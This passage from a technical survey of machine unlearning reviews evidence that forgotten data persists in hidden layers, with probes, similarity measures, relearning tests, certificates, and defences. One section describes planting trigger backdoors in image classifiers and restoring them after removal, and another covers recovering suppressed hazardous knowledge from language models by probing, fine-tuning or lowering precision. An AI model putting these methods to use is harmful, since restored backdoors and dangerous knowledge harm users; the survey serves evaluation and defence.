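The rule would be useless for yes-or-no questions, since a model guessing at random on 15 versions of a question would almost certainly be right at least once. They therefore wrote 100 questions about little-known historical episodes, such as the Cod Wars, with dates, names or places as answers. Llama-3.2-3B had learned these facts in its original training, so there was no model retrained without them for comparison, but few correct answers should be due to chance.

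Testing 15 rewordings instead of one question raised the measured knowledge by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for unlearned ones. On RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people, the increase ranged from 6% to 28% across unlearning methods. Such differences can change how the methods rank, because those whose forgetting depends most on exact wording drop furthest. However, Singh and colleagues found a change in ranking on RWKU when they scored answers with a language model instead of by word overlap, so it is less certain that rewording alone changes the ranking.

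By this strict standard, the original model got 76% of the historical facts right, the SimNPO model 32%, the RMU model 12% and the NPO model 6%. Gupta and colleagues' attack succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO on the same Llama model. Singh and colleagues unlearned five wordings of each question instead of one, and didn't use an attacker that kept revising its questions. But they also chose answers that are hard to guess, and their judge agreed closely with people. Running Gupta and colleagues' attack on a retrained model would show how much of the difference comes from guessing and lenient scoring.

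## What remains inside a model whose outputs look clean

Even if a tester asks about a forgotten fact in hundreds of ways, the fact might remain in the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, without affecting any answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of outputs can rule this out.

### Two models with the same outputs

A classifier turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$. Its last layer multiplies the features by weights $V$ and adds constants $b$ to get a score for each class. Take any unlearned model $g$ and the original model $f$. Now build a third model, $\tilde g$, whose last hidden layer holds the features of both, and give the original model's features a weight of zero:

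$$\tilde g(x) = V_g\,h_g(x) + 0\cdot h_f(x) + b_g = g(x)$$

The combined model $\tilde g$ gives the same scores as $g$ for every input, yet its hidden layer holds all the features of the original model. Any measure that a tester computes from outputs is therefore the same for both models, including accuracy on the forget set, the success of U-LiRA and the distance from a retrained model's outputs. Testing on out-of-distribution inputs doesn't help, because the two models agree on those too.

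Bhattacharjee and colleagues built such a model for handwritten digits, using a retrained network as $g$. Its outputs matched the retrained network's exactly, but a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the hidden features) explained 86% of the variation in whether an image showed the forgotten digit, compared with 84% in the original network.

Nobody is likely to build the combined model in practice, but deleting a class's output unit has much the same effect. If a developer removes "cat" from a classifier's labels, its accuracy on cats falls to zero. Its accuracy on everything else can rise but not fall, because a dog it used to mistake for a cat now gets the second-best label, which may be correct. The hidden layers don't change. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that established unlearning methods gave comparable output results when they could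 change only the last layer.

Features with zero weight in the last layer never affect an answer, so an attacker who sees only outputs gains nothing from them. They matter if someone has the model's weights and can attach a new last layer or train the model further, or if the developer has promised removal and not just suppression.

The proof needs a model with room for the extra features. Deep networks usually have plenty, but a model that is linear in a fixed set of known features does not. Its outputs on enough different inputs determine all its weights, so they can show whether information remains. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a second construction, which adds a fixed vector that the last layer maps to zero to the features of every forgotten example. In a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 512 features feed ten outputs, so at least 502 independent directions in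 feature space have no effect on the scores. Both constructions show that information *could* remain in the model, but experiments are needed to find out whether real unlearning methods leave any.

### Why a probe should not score zero

The simplest experiment is to freeze the unlearned network, train a linear probe on labelled images that include the forgotten class, and measure how well the probe recognises that class. Gao and colleagues did this for several methods, and the table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Except for the original model, the models' own outputs were right on at most 5.5% of these images.

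| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | TinyImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 75% | 76% | 66% |
| Retrained | 77% | 85% | 61% | 30% |
| SalUn | 93% | 78% | 73% | 57% |
| SCRUB | 75% | 72% | 67% | 57% |
| NegGrad+ | 67% | 67% | 62% | 55% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that a probe can recover nearly the original accuracy from models that seem to have forgotten a class, but it also reaches 77% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model that was never trained on the class. The probe learns the class from the labelled images used to train it, and needs only general features, such as fur or wheels, that the network learned from other classes. When the developer deleted one CIFAR-100 class, the probe did better on the retrained model than on any of the others, including the original.

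The retrained model's score is therefore the right target. By that standard, SalUn left a lot of information in the model on CIFAR-10, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ removed slightly too much. The evidence of leftover information is clearer when the developer deletes many classes. After deleting 20 TinyImageNet classes, all three methods scored at least 24 points above the retrained model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called ProbeGap, the distance between a model's probe score and the average score of several retrained models. They tested it on a ResNet-18 made to forget the cat images in CIFAR-10. When they trained a new last layer on each model's features, it recognised 65% to 67% of cats for the five retrained models and 88% for the SalUn model, although the SalUn model itself never output the label "cat".

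Another method, a projection edit, finds the directions in which the forgotten images' activations differ most from the rest and removes those directions from one layer. After this edit, the new last layer recognised no cats. This is over-unlearning rather than perfect forgetting. A network that has never seen a cat can still learn to recognise most cats from labelled examples, but the edited network's features no longer allowed this.

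Probe scores from different studies are hard to compare. For CIFAR-10 models retrained without one class, the three papers report 77%, 66% and 45%. The deleted class and the probe training differed between papers, so a score means little without scores from retrained models probed the same way in the same study.

### Ten retrained models as a reference

Yong and colleagues compare whole patterns of features. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 without its aeroplane images to see how much retrained models differ from one another, and set aside another retrained model as a check.

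Two networks can learn the same thing and store it in different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron would be misleading. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids this by asking whether both networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Let each row of $X$ hold one network's features for an image, and each row of $Y$ the other network's features for the same image, with the averages subtracted. Then $XX^\top$ is a table of how similar every pair of images looks to the first network, $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second, and

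$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The denominator removes the effect of overall scale. A value of 1 means the tables have the same pattern, and a value near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

On aeroplane images, the similarity between retrained models ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. The spare retrained model fell inside this range, but every unlearned model fell outside it. SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening (SSD) both had 0% accuracy on the forget set and at least 97% on the retain set, so they would have passed the usual output tests.

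Yong and colleagues also ran a relearning test, in which they trained each model on five aeroplane pictures and counted the epochs until it recognised 90% of the aeroplanes in the test set. The table shows the results alongside the probe scores. Amnesiac is an unlearning method from 2021, and POUR-D is a newer one designed to change the features as well as the outputs.

| Model | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Epochs to relearn | Runs that relearned | Accuracy on other classes after relearning |
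|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98% | – | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45% | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46% | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70% | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70% | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 75% | – | 0 of 3 | – |

SCRUB's similarity of 0.517 is lower than the original model's, so on this measure unlearning moved the model further from the retrained models. But low similarity doesn't show that the model still remembers aeroplanes, because damage to the model also lowers it. The unlearning method UNSIR cut accuracy on the retain set to 28% and had the lowest similarity, at 0.017. The range for retrained models may also be too narrow. Yong and colleagues started those models from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably makes them more alike than models trained from random weights.

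The evidence against SSD is the strongest. Its features differed from a retrained model's, and a probe recognised more aeroplanes from them. The SSD model also relearned aeroplanes in fewer epochs than the retrained model while staying accurate on other classes. POUR-D shows the same pattern, though one of its three runs failed to relearn.

The measures give conflicting results for the other two methods. SCRUB relearned aeroplanes fastest, but by then it misclassified every image from the other classes, so it had probably learned to answer "aeroplane" to everything. Its probe score was almost the same as the retrained model's. Amnesiac had a high probe score but never relearned the class. Relearning speed is therefore poor evidence unless the model still works afterwards, and none of these measures is reliable enough to use alone.

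Yong and colleagues treat their similarity test as one-sided. A model that falls outside the range of retrained models differs from them in a way that its outputs didn't reveal, but one that falls inside could still hold information that CKA doesn't pick up.

### A backdoor that comes back

A *backdoor* is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model during training. The attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The trained model gives that label to any image that contains the trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so an image that does is an out-of-distribution input, and a model with a backdoor can look normal on every standard test.

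Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-18s by altering 450 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The triggers were a small white patch, a faint noise pattern blended into the picture, and a slight warping of the whole image. The defender knew about only 45 of the altered images. After retraining without those 45, the attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, because the other 405 still trained the model to respond to the trigger.

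The retraining removed the influence of the 45 images, but the defender wants to remove the whole behaviour. The right comparison is therefore a model that never trained on any of the 450 images.

The defence was a projection edit of either the last layer or a middle one, whichever did better on validation images. It cut the attack's success to 1.5% for the patch, 7.8% for the noise and 5.5% for the warp, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The middle layer was better for the patch and the warp, and the last layer for the noise.

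Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained the edited models further on 120 clean images and eight of the known altered images at each step. The table shows how often the trigger worked on validation images.

| Trigger | Model | Before | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Last-layer edit | 40% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Patch | Middle-layer edit | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch | Never had the backdoor | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
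| Noise | Last-layer edit | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | Middle-layer edit | 15% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | Never had the backdoor | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
| Warp | Last-layer edit | 15% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Warp | Middle-layer edit | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| Warp | Never had the backdoor | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |

One step restored the attack after a last-layer edit, while the attack's success rate on a model without the backdoor stayed at 1% or 2%. A new trigger of the same kind worked only 1% to 6% of the time after one step, so the edited models weren't just quick to learn any trigger. After the middle-layer edit, the patch and warp attacks took longer to return, but they were back within five to ten steps.

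The later steps are weaker evidence because the extra training also teaches the backdoor to a model that never had it. After five steps, the noise trigger worked on a clean model 88% of the time. The patch trigger gives the clearest comparison at that point: it worked 98% of the time on the edited model and 4% of the time on the clean one.

The last-layer edit leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and probes of their features explain why the backdoor returned quickly. When a new last layer was trained on those features, the patch triggered the backdoor 94% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a clean model's features. For the noise trigger, the figures were 100% and 58%, so even a network never trained on that trigger has features that help detect it.

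SalUn is harder to judge because two tests gave different results. It reduced the attack's success to 1.4% or less, but training a new last layer on its features raised that to between 79% and 100%, which suggests the backdoor was still there. Under further training, however, the model relearned the noise and warp triggers no faster than a clean model learned them. An attacker who can replace the last layer could easily restore SalUn's backdoor, but one who can only fine-tune the whole network for a few steps might gain little from it.

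### Hidden states in language models

The last layer of a language model turns the hidden state, the list of numbers it receives from the layer below, into a score for every token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A change to the hidden state that shifts all the scores equally therefore does not affect the text, so a model could hold information in the direction of that change without it appearing in the output.

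*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem with separate bounds on what the output reveals about a secret and what the hidden state contains about it. The first bound depends on a quantity set by the last layer, and the second on a quantity set by the layers below. A developer could reduce the first quantity to zero without changing the second. The theorem assumes that part of the hidden state is random noise unrelated to the prompt. In an ordinary network the prompt determines the whole hidden state, so the paper's experiments are better evidence than its theorem.

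In those experiments, the researchers attached a new output layer to each layer of an unlearned model in turn. They trained it on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested it on the rest. Unlike the probes on image classifiers, this probe produces free text. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, it recovered passages that the unlearned models' own outputs no longer reproduced. Asked what year a party took place, models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a third method answered 2004, 2000 and 2001. The new output layer, attached a few layers below the top, gave the correct year, 2005, for all three.

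On WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge, RMU had done well in earlier tests that used linear probes to pick among a few answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered much more from the hidden states of the RMU-unlearned model with their free-text probe, which writes the answers out.

These probes were not run on a retrained model, so it is hard to say how much of the recovered material was still in the unlearned model. A new output layer for a 7-billion-parameter model has over 100 million weights and trains on questions about the same material it is tested on, so it may learn some of the answers during that training. Some of the probe's correct answers may also be lucky guesses, like the retrained model's in the *Leak@k* tests.

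Other evidence suggests that unlearning changes mostly the later layers. Xiang and colleagues compared a model's hidden states for the same text before and after unlearning, and found the states very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers. They conclude that the model's encoding of the sensitive knowledge is largely intact. This is plausible, but a single fact may account for only a small part of a hidden state, so the state could look almost the same even if the fact had been removed.

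Further training or reduced numerical precision can restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. NPO lowered a Llama 2 model's score for continuing the forgotten news articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3 out of 100. Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained the model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, and the score rose to 41.5. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a low-precision attack among the tests of its own method.

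Some of that rise may be new learning. After the same training, models unlearned with SimNPO and gradient difference scored 78.9 and 73.2, well above the original model's 56.3, so they must have learned some of the text during the attack. Running the same 75 steps on a retrained model would show how much of the rise is new learning, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report that test.

They also tried training a model so that probes could recover less from its hidden states. If information left in the hidden states makes relearning quick, this training should slow it down. It did on the news articles, where the model scored 26.8 after relearning. On TOFU, the model ended with the same score as the NPO model, 20.4, so the link is less certain there.

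A better test trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and measures its recall of the others, which that training can't have taught it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) scores relearning this way. It also compares methods at similar levels of forgetting, so that a method doesn't look robust merely because it started from a lower score.

Failed attacks need equally careful interpretation. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the knowledge returns after enough training, whichever unlearning method was used, so it is more useful to compare how quickly it returns. The result also depends heavily on the attacker's settings. Too low a learning rate recovered nothing, and too high a rate ruined the model. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a basic training algorithm, no model recovered anything, whether or not it had seen the deleted data. A developer who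 tried only that attack could easily conclude that the model had forgotten the data when the test was just badly tuned.

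## What proofs and defences protect against

By definition, a certificate of unlearning limits every attack on the unlearned model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Without one, a developer who sees an attack fail learns only that the model resisted that particular attack.

### The limit on any attack

Take one deleted record. An attacker inspects a model and either flags the record as deleted training data or does not. Let $R$ be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to flag it. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the chance that unlearning produces a model in $R$, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that retraining does. The second inequality in the definition of certified unlearning becomes

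$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithms and all the other records and has unlimited computing power, because the definition covers every set of models. It also covers altered copies of a deleted image, which RURK was designed to handle.

If $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can have a true positive rate of at most 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula gives a bound of 148%, so it does not limit the attacker's true positive rate.

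The first inequality in the definition, applied to the models outside $R$, gives a second limit:

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of non-members that the attacker correctly leaves unflagged. It is highest where the two limits meet, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

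The maximum is 52.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.3% at $\varepsilon = 5$.

The allowance $\delta$ needs to be very small, because a procedure that published the whole forget set with probability $\delta$ and otherwise retrained perfectly would satisfy the definition.

U-LiRA's game differs slightly because the attacker always receives an unlearned model. If the forget set is a random sample, the proof has to go from an unlearned model to a retrained one and back, which gives a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 1%, a true positive rate of 5% in that game would not disprove the certificate.

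### Attackers the certificate leaves out

The definition covers only the new model, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who also has the old one. Exact deletion doesn't protect against this attacker either. The certificate also doesn't protect a deleted fact that the retained data repeats, or people whose records stay in the training data.

It also assumes that nobody chooses the forget set after seeing the published model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that deletion can differ from retraining when someone does. Suppose a model uses ten randomly chosen training images as its features, and anyone can see which ten in the published model. The deletion method replaces one of the ten only if someone deletes it. This matches retraining exactly for any forget set chosen in advance. But if a requester sees the ten images and deletes only others, all ten will stay. If 100 images remain,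 retraining would pick the same ten about once in 17 trillion tries.

Deletion requests can also do harm when the developer carries them out faithfully. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can damage a language model's knowledge of one subject by requesting the deletion of others.

### Exact deletion by subtraction

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' exact method, from late 2026, relies on a classifier that a developer can fit using only sums over the training data. Each image becomes a list of features $\phi$, calculated by a rule fixed in advance, and $y$ marks its correct class. The weights are

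$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}B, \qquad G = \sum \phi\phi^\top, \qquad B = \sum \phi y^\top$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. To delete an image, the developer subtracts its terms from $G$ and $B$ and solves again.

The full procedure also includes choices that a deletion could change. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the developer picks $\lambda$ from eight candidates using validation images. The developer then uses the model to label 44,000 unlabelled images, refits it using those labels, and repeats this for three rounds. If a deletion changes one label, that change can affect every later round.

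Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid rechecking everything by bounding how far a deletion can move the scores. If the weights change by $\Delta$, the gap between any two class scores for an image changes by at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

With a feature vector of length 10 and a weight change of size 0.01, the top class's lead can shrink by at most about 0.14. An image whose top class leads by 0.5 must therefore keep its label, while one with a lead of 0.1 needs rechecking. The developer works through the rounds in order and rechecks only the close cases.

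By their theorem, this reproduces the retrained model for every deletion request if the features don't depend on the data and the procedure breaks ties in a fixed order. Since nothing is random once the features are fixed, the result also holds when people choose their requests after seeing earlier models. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle flip a very close choice, though none did in 2,400 requests across three datasets.

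The method gives up either accuracy or coverage. It reaches 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hand-designed features, or 98% with a pretrained network, but it can't delete the images that network was pretrained on. Self-training, one of the steps that made the theorem difficult, lowered the 49% to 45.5%.

The speed gain is also limited, because solving the equations takes about the same time however few records the developer deletes. With 45,000 images and 1,024 features, this limits deletion to about 130 times the speed of refitting. For the full procedure on datasets with 100 to 200 classes, deleting a labelled image was only about three times faster than starting again. The developer also has to store up to 1.14 GB of features for individual images to run the rechecks, and remove the deleted person's entries from them.

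Certified removal, which adds noise to an approximate deletion, scored 94.8% in one comparison, while the exact method scored 96.2%. Retraining this classifier always gives the same weights, and a noisy model would almost never match them exactly, so the standard for certification is a retrained model with the same noise added.

### Which retrained model?

All these guarantees assume that "retraining" means one specific procedure. But companies train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safe behaviour, and the order affects the result. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether an unlearning rule that uses only gradients on the forget set, such as gradient ascent or NPO, can bring models with different training histories to the same retrained target.

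Their proof concerns two linear regressions fitted to the same two datasets in opposite orders. Both then undergo gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ on $k$ forget examples, whose features form the matrix $X$. After $t$ steps, the difference between their weights is

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0$$

With one forget example, a single feature equal to 1 and a step size of 0.05, the difference between the two models grows by 10% per step. A difference of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps, so they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

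This is weaker evidence about the effect of training order than it seems. Gradient ascent on squared error drives a model's predictions exponentially far from any fixed target, whatever its training history, unless the model fits the forget examples perfectly. A long run would fail anyway, so short runs are more interesting.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in short runs on the same four datasets. One dataset contained refusals to unsafe requests, and they varied whether it came first, second, third or last. They then trained the models to unlearn the refusals for one epoch. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals came first, but by only 2.9 when they came last. The most recently learned material was the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations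 of model and method. On two of the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the order of the datasets.

Training order also affected whether forgetting carried over to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two differently worded answers to each unsafe prompt, then had it unlearn one of them. The other answer also became unlikely under only two of the six training orders.

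These experiments compare the training orders with one another, not with retrained models, so they don't show how far any result was from its target. Models with different histories may need different amounts of unlearning. A developer can make the standard definite by including the order of the stages in the definition of retraining, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues include the choice of $\lambda$. Each history then has its own target, but a method that uses only the forget set and the current weights can't identify it. Yu and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't cover certified methods or methods that use the retain set.

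### Noise and differential privacy

Differential privacy can protect against attackers who compare model versions. It requires that adding or removing any one record changes the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus $\delta$. Suppose a developer trains a model this way, deletes a record and retrains from scratch with the same method. Only the first model depended on the deleted record, so the $e^\varepsilon$ limit still applies to someone who has both models and tries to tell whether the developer ever used that record. A retained record affected both models, so its limit loosens to $e^{2\varepsilon}$. Xue and colleagues found that differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy.

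In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) tested adding noise only during unlearning, which could save computation. They used CIFAR-10 and calibrated the noise to nominal values of $\varepsilon$. The formal guarantee did not apply, because it requires noisy original training and a type of loss that deep networks don't have. At a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1, U-LiRA's AUC was 0.523, but test accuracy was only 68.2%. At 16, accuracy recovered to 79.8% and the AUC rose to 0.650. NegGrad+ without any noise had an AUC of 0.545 and an accuracy of 80.8%. Adding noise shouldn't increase leakage, so the noisy method probably forgot less for some other reason, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

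Another shortcut is to train the original model with differential privacy and then apply a heuristic unlearning method. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) tested this with selective synaptic dampening, SalUn and an older method that modifies the weights directly. They trained 500 ResNet-18s on random halves of the data and estimated each image's true and false positive rates. To save computation, their attack uses two shadow models, one trained with the image and one without, and shows each 100 flipped, rotated or shifted copies of it. On CIFAR-10, the attack had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.706 for a standard LiRA attack that took nine times as long.

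In the differentially private models, every deleted image became harder to detect. But after unlearning, some retained images were easier to detect than the promised limit allowed, especially when the developer had deleted the images most at risk. Gu and colleagues link this to the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records leaves others more exposed.

A simpler reason to expect the guarantee to fail is that it doesn't cover heuristic methods that reuse the retained images without adding noise. Differential privacy survives any later processing that doesn't use the training data again, and the retained images are part of that data.

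It is much less certain how often the limit is actually broken. Gu and colleagues write their test in two ways, one comparing $\varepsilon$ with the ratio TPR/FPR and the other with its logarithm. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the first version allows a ratio of 2, while the correct limit, ignoring $\delta$, is about 7.4. Estimates based on roughly 250 models with each image and 250 without it will also put some images over the limit by chance. Models retrained with differential privacy would be a useful control, because any apparent breach in them must come from estimation error or a faulty implementation.

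### Hiding probabilities

Publishing only labels is a defence against attackers who can query the model but can't see its weights. It leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, although users lose the confidence scores. Label-only attacks have defeated it on retrained models, so a developer who wants to rely on it should first test it against one.

### Moving the weights

WARP defends against attackers who may have the model's weights from before and after unlearning and know the unlearning algorithm. It relies on the fact that different weights can give the same predictions. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the output unchanged. WARP alternates such changes, called *teleportation*, with ordinary unlearning steps. It chooses changes that shrink the gradients of the forgotten examples and move the weights further from the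 original model, so that an attacker can learn less about the deleted data by comparing the two models.

The table shows attack AUCs on CIFAR-10 with and without WARP. The unlearning method PGU restricts updates to directions that should have little effect on the model's performance on the retained data, and Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set.

| Method | New model's outputs | Same attack, most memorized images | Both sets of weights | Test accuracy |
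|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 → 0.516 | 0.649 → 0.598 | 0.642 → 0.614 | 80.8% → 79.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.543 → 0.526 | 0.710 → 0.610 | 0.700 → 0.657 | 81.5% → 81.3% |
| SalUn | 0.572 → 0.565 | 0.910 → 0.826 | 0.721 → 0.705 | 80.2% → 80.3% |
| PGU | 0.636 → 0.631 | 0.910 → 0.875 | 0.659 → 0.533 | 80.4% → 80.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.725 → 0.661 | 0.902 → 0.865 | 0.938 → 0.907 | 81.6% → 81.8% |

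WARP lowered every AUC in the table with little loss of accuracy, but several remained high. Maheri and colleagues report that it reduced the advantage of an attacker with both sets of weights by up to 92%. When advantage is calculated as AUC minus 0.5, the reduction is 79% for PGU, the best case, and 7% for Bad Teacher, for which they report 49%.

A change to the weights that preserved every prediction could not affect an attack that uses only the model's outputs. The version of WARP in the table is designed to preserve predictions only on retained data, so it can change how the model treats forgotten images. Some of its benefit may come from changing the unlearning itself rather than from hiding the weights.

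The U-LiRA tests used an attacker properly adapted to the defence, whose shadow models went through the same unlearning method and the same teleportation. For reconstruction, Maheri and colleagues also tried an attacker who searches for the deleted image and the hidden rescaling together. This attacker recovered noticeably more than an unadapted one when the rescaling was mild, but had no advantage when the rescaling varied widely. That is encouraging, though a failed search doesn't prove that the rescaling is hard to undo. An attacker with both sets of weights could instead rescale every neuron in each model to a standard size before comparing the models, which might remove much of the rescaling's effect without a search.

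### Training against a simulated attacker

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning*, defend against someone who can query both models, using Chen and colleagues' attack as a simulated opponent. Training alternates between two steps. The first moves the model towards a substitute retrained on only 20% of the retain set, while preserving accuracy. The second adjusts the weights to bring the simulated attacker's output for deleted records close to 0.5:

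$$\text{loss} = \left|\,\text{attack output} - 0.5\,\right|$$

After retraining, this gap was about 0.5 on the Adult census data. The defence reduced it to less than 0.1 there and to about 0.2 on three image datasets. Test accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of the retrained model's, and the method ran up to 37 times faster than retraining.

The evaluation uses the same kind of attack that the defence trains against, so it doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the defence could do. Such an attacker could apply the defence to shadow models and train a new classifier on the results. The measure also covers only deleted records. If the attack outputs 0.5 for all of them but 0.1 for records that were never used, an attacker can still tell the two groups apart.

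Liu and colleagues give a bound on the attacker's success, but its proof assumes that the attack's average output is 0.5, the result the defence was supposed to achieve.

Another of their results suggests that the defence leaves a new trace. An ordinary membership attack classed 48% to 62% of the deleted records as training data in the retrained models, but at most 4% in the defended ones. Liu and colleagues treat the lower figure as better erasure. Compared with the retrained models, it looks like over-unlearning, and an attacker could exploit it if the defended model responds more normally to records never used in training.

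When the researchers deleted a whole CIFAR-10 class, the defended model still recognised between 2.5% and 13.4% of its images, while a retrained model recognised none. They attribute this to the effort to hide the deletion. Anyone with the old model would notice a sudden drop to zero, so a developer who wants to hide the deletion from them may have to produce a model that behaves differently from a retrained one.
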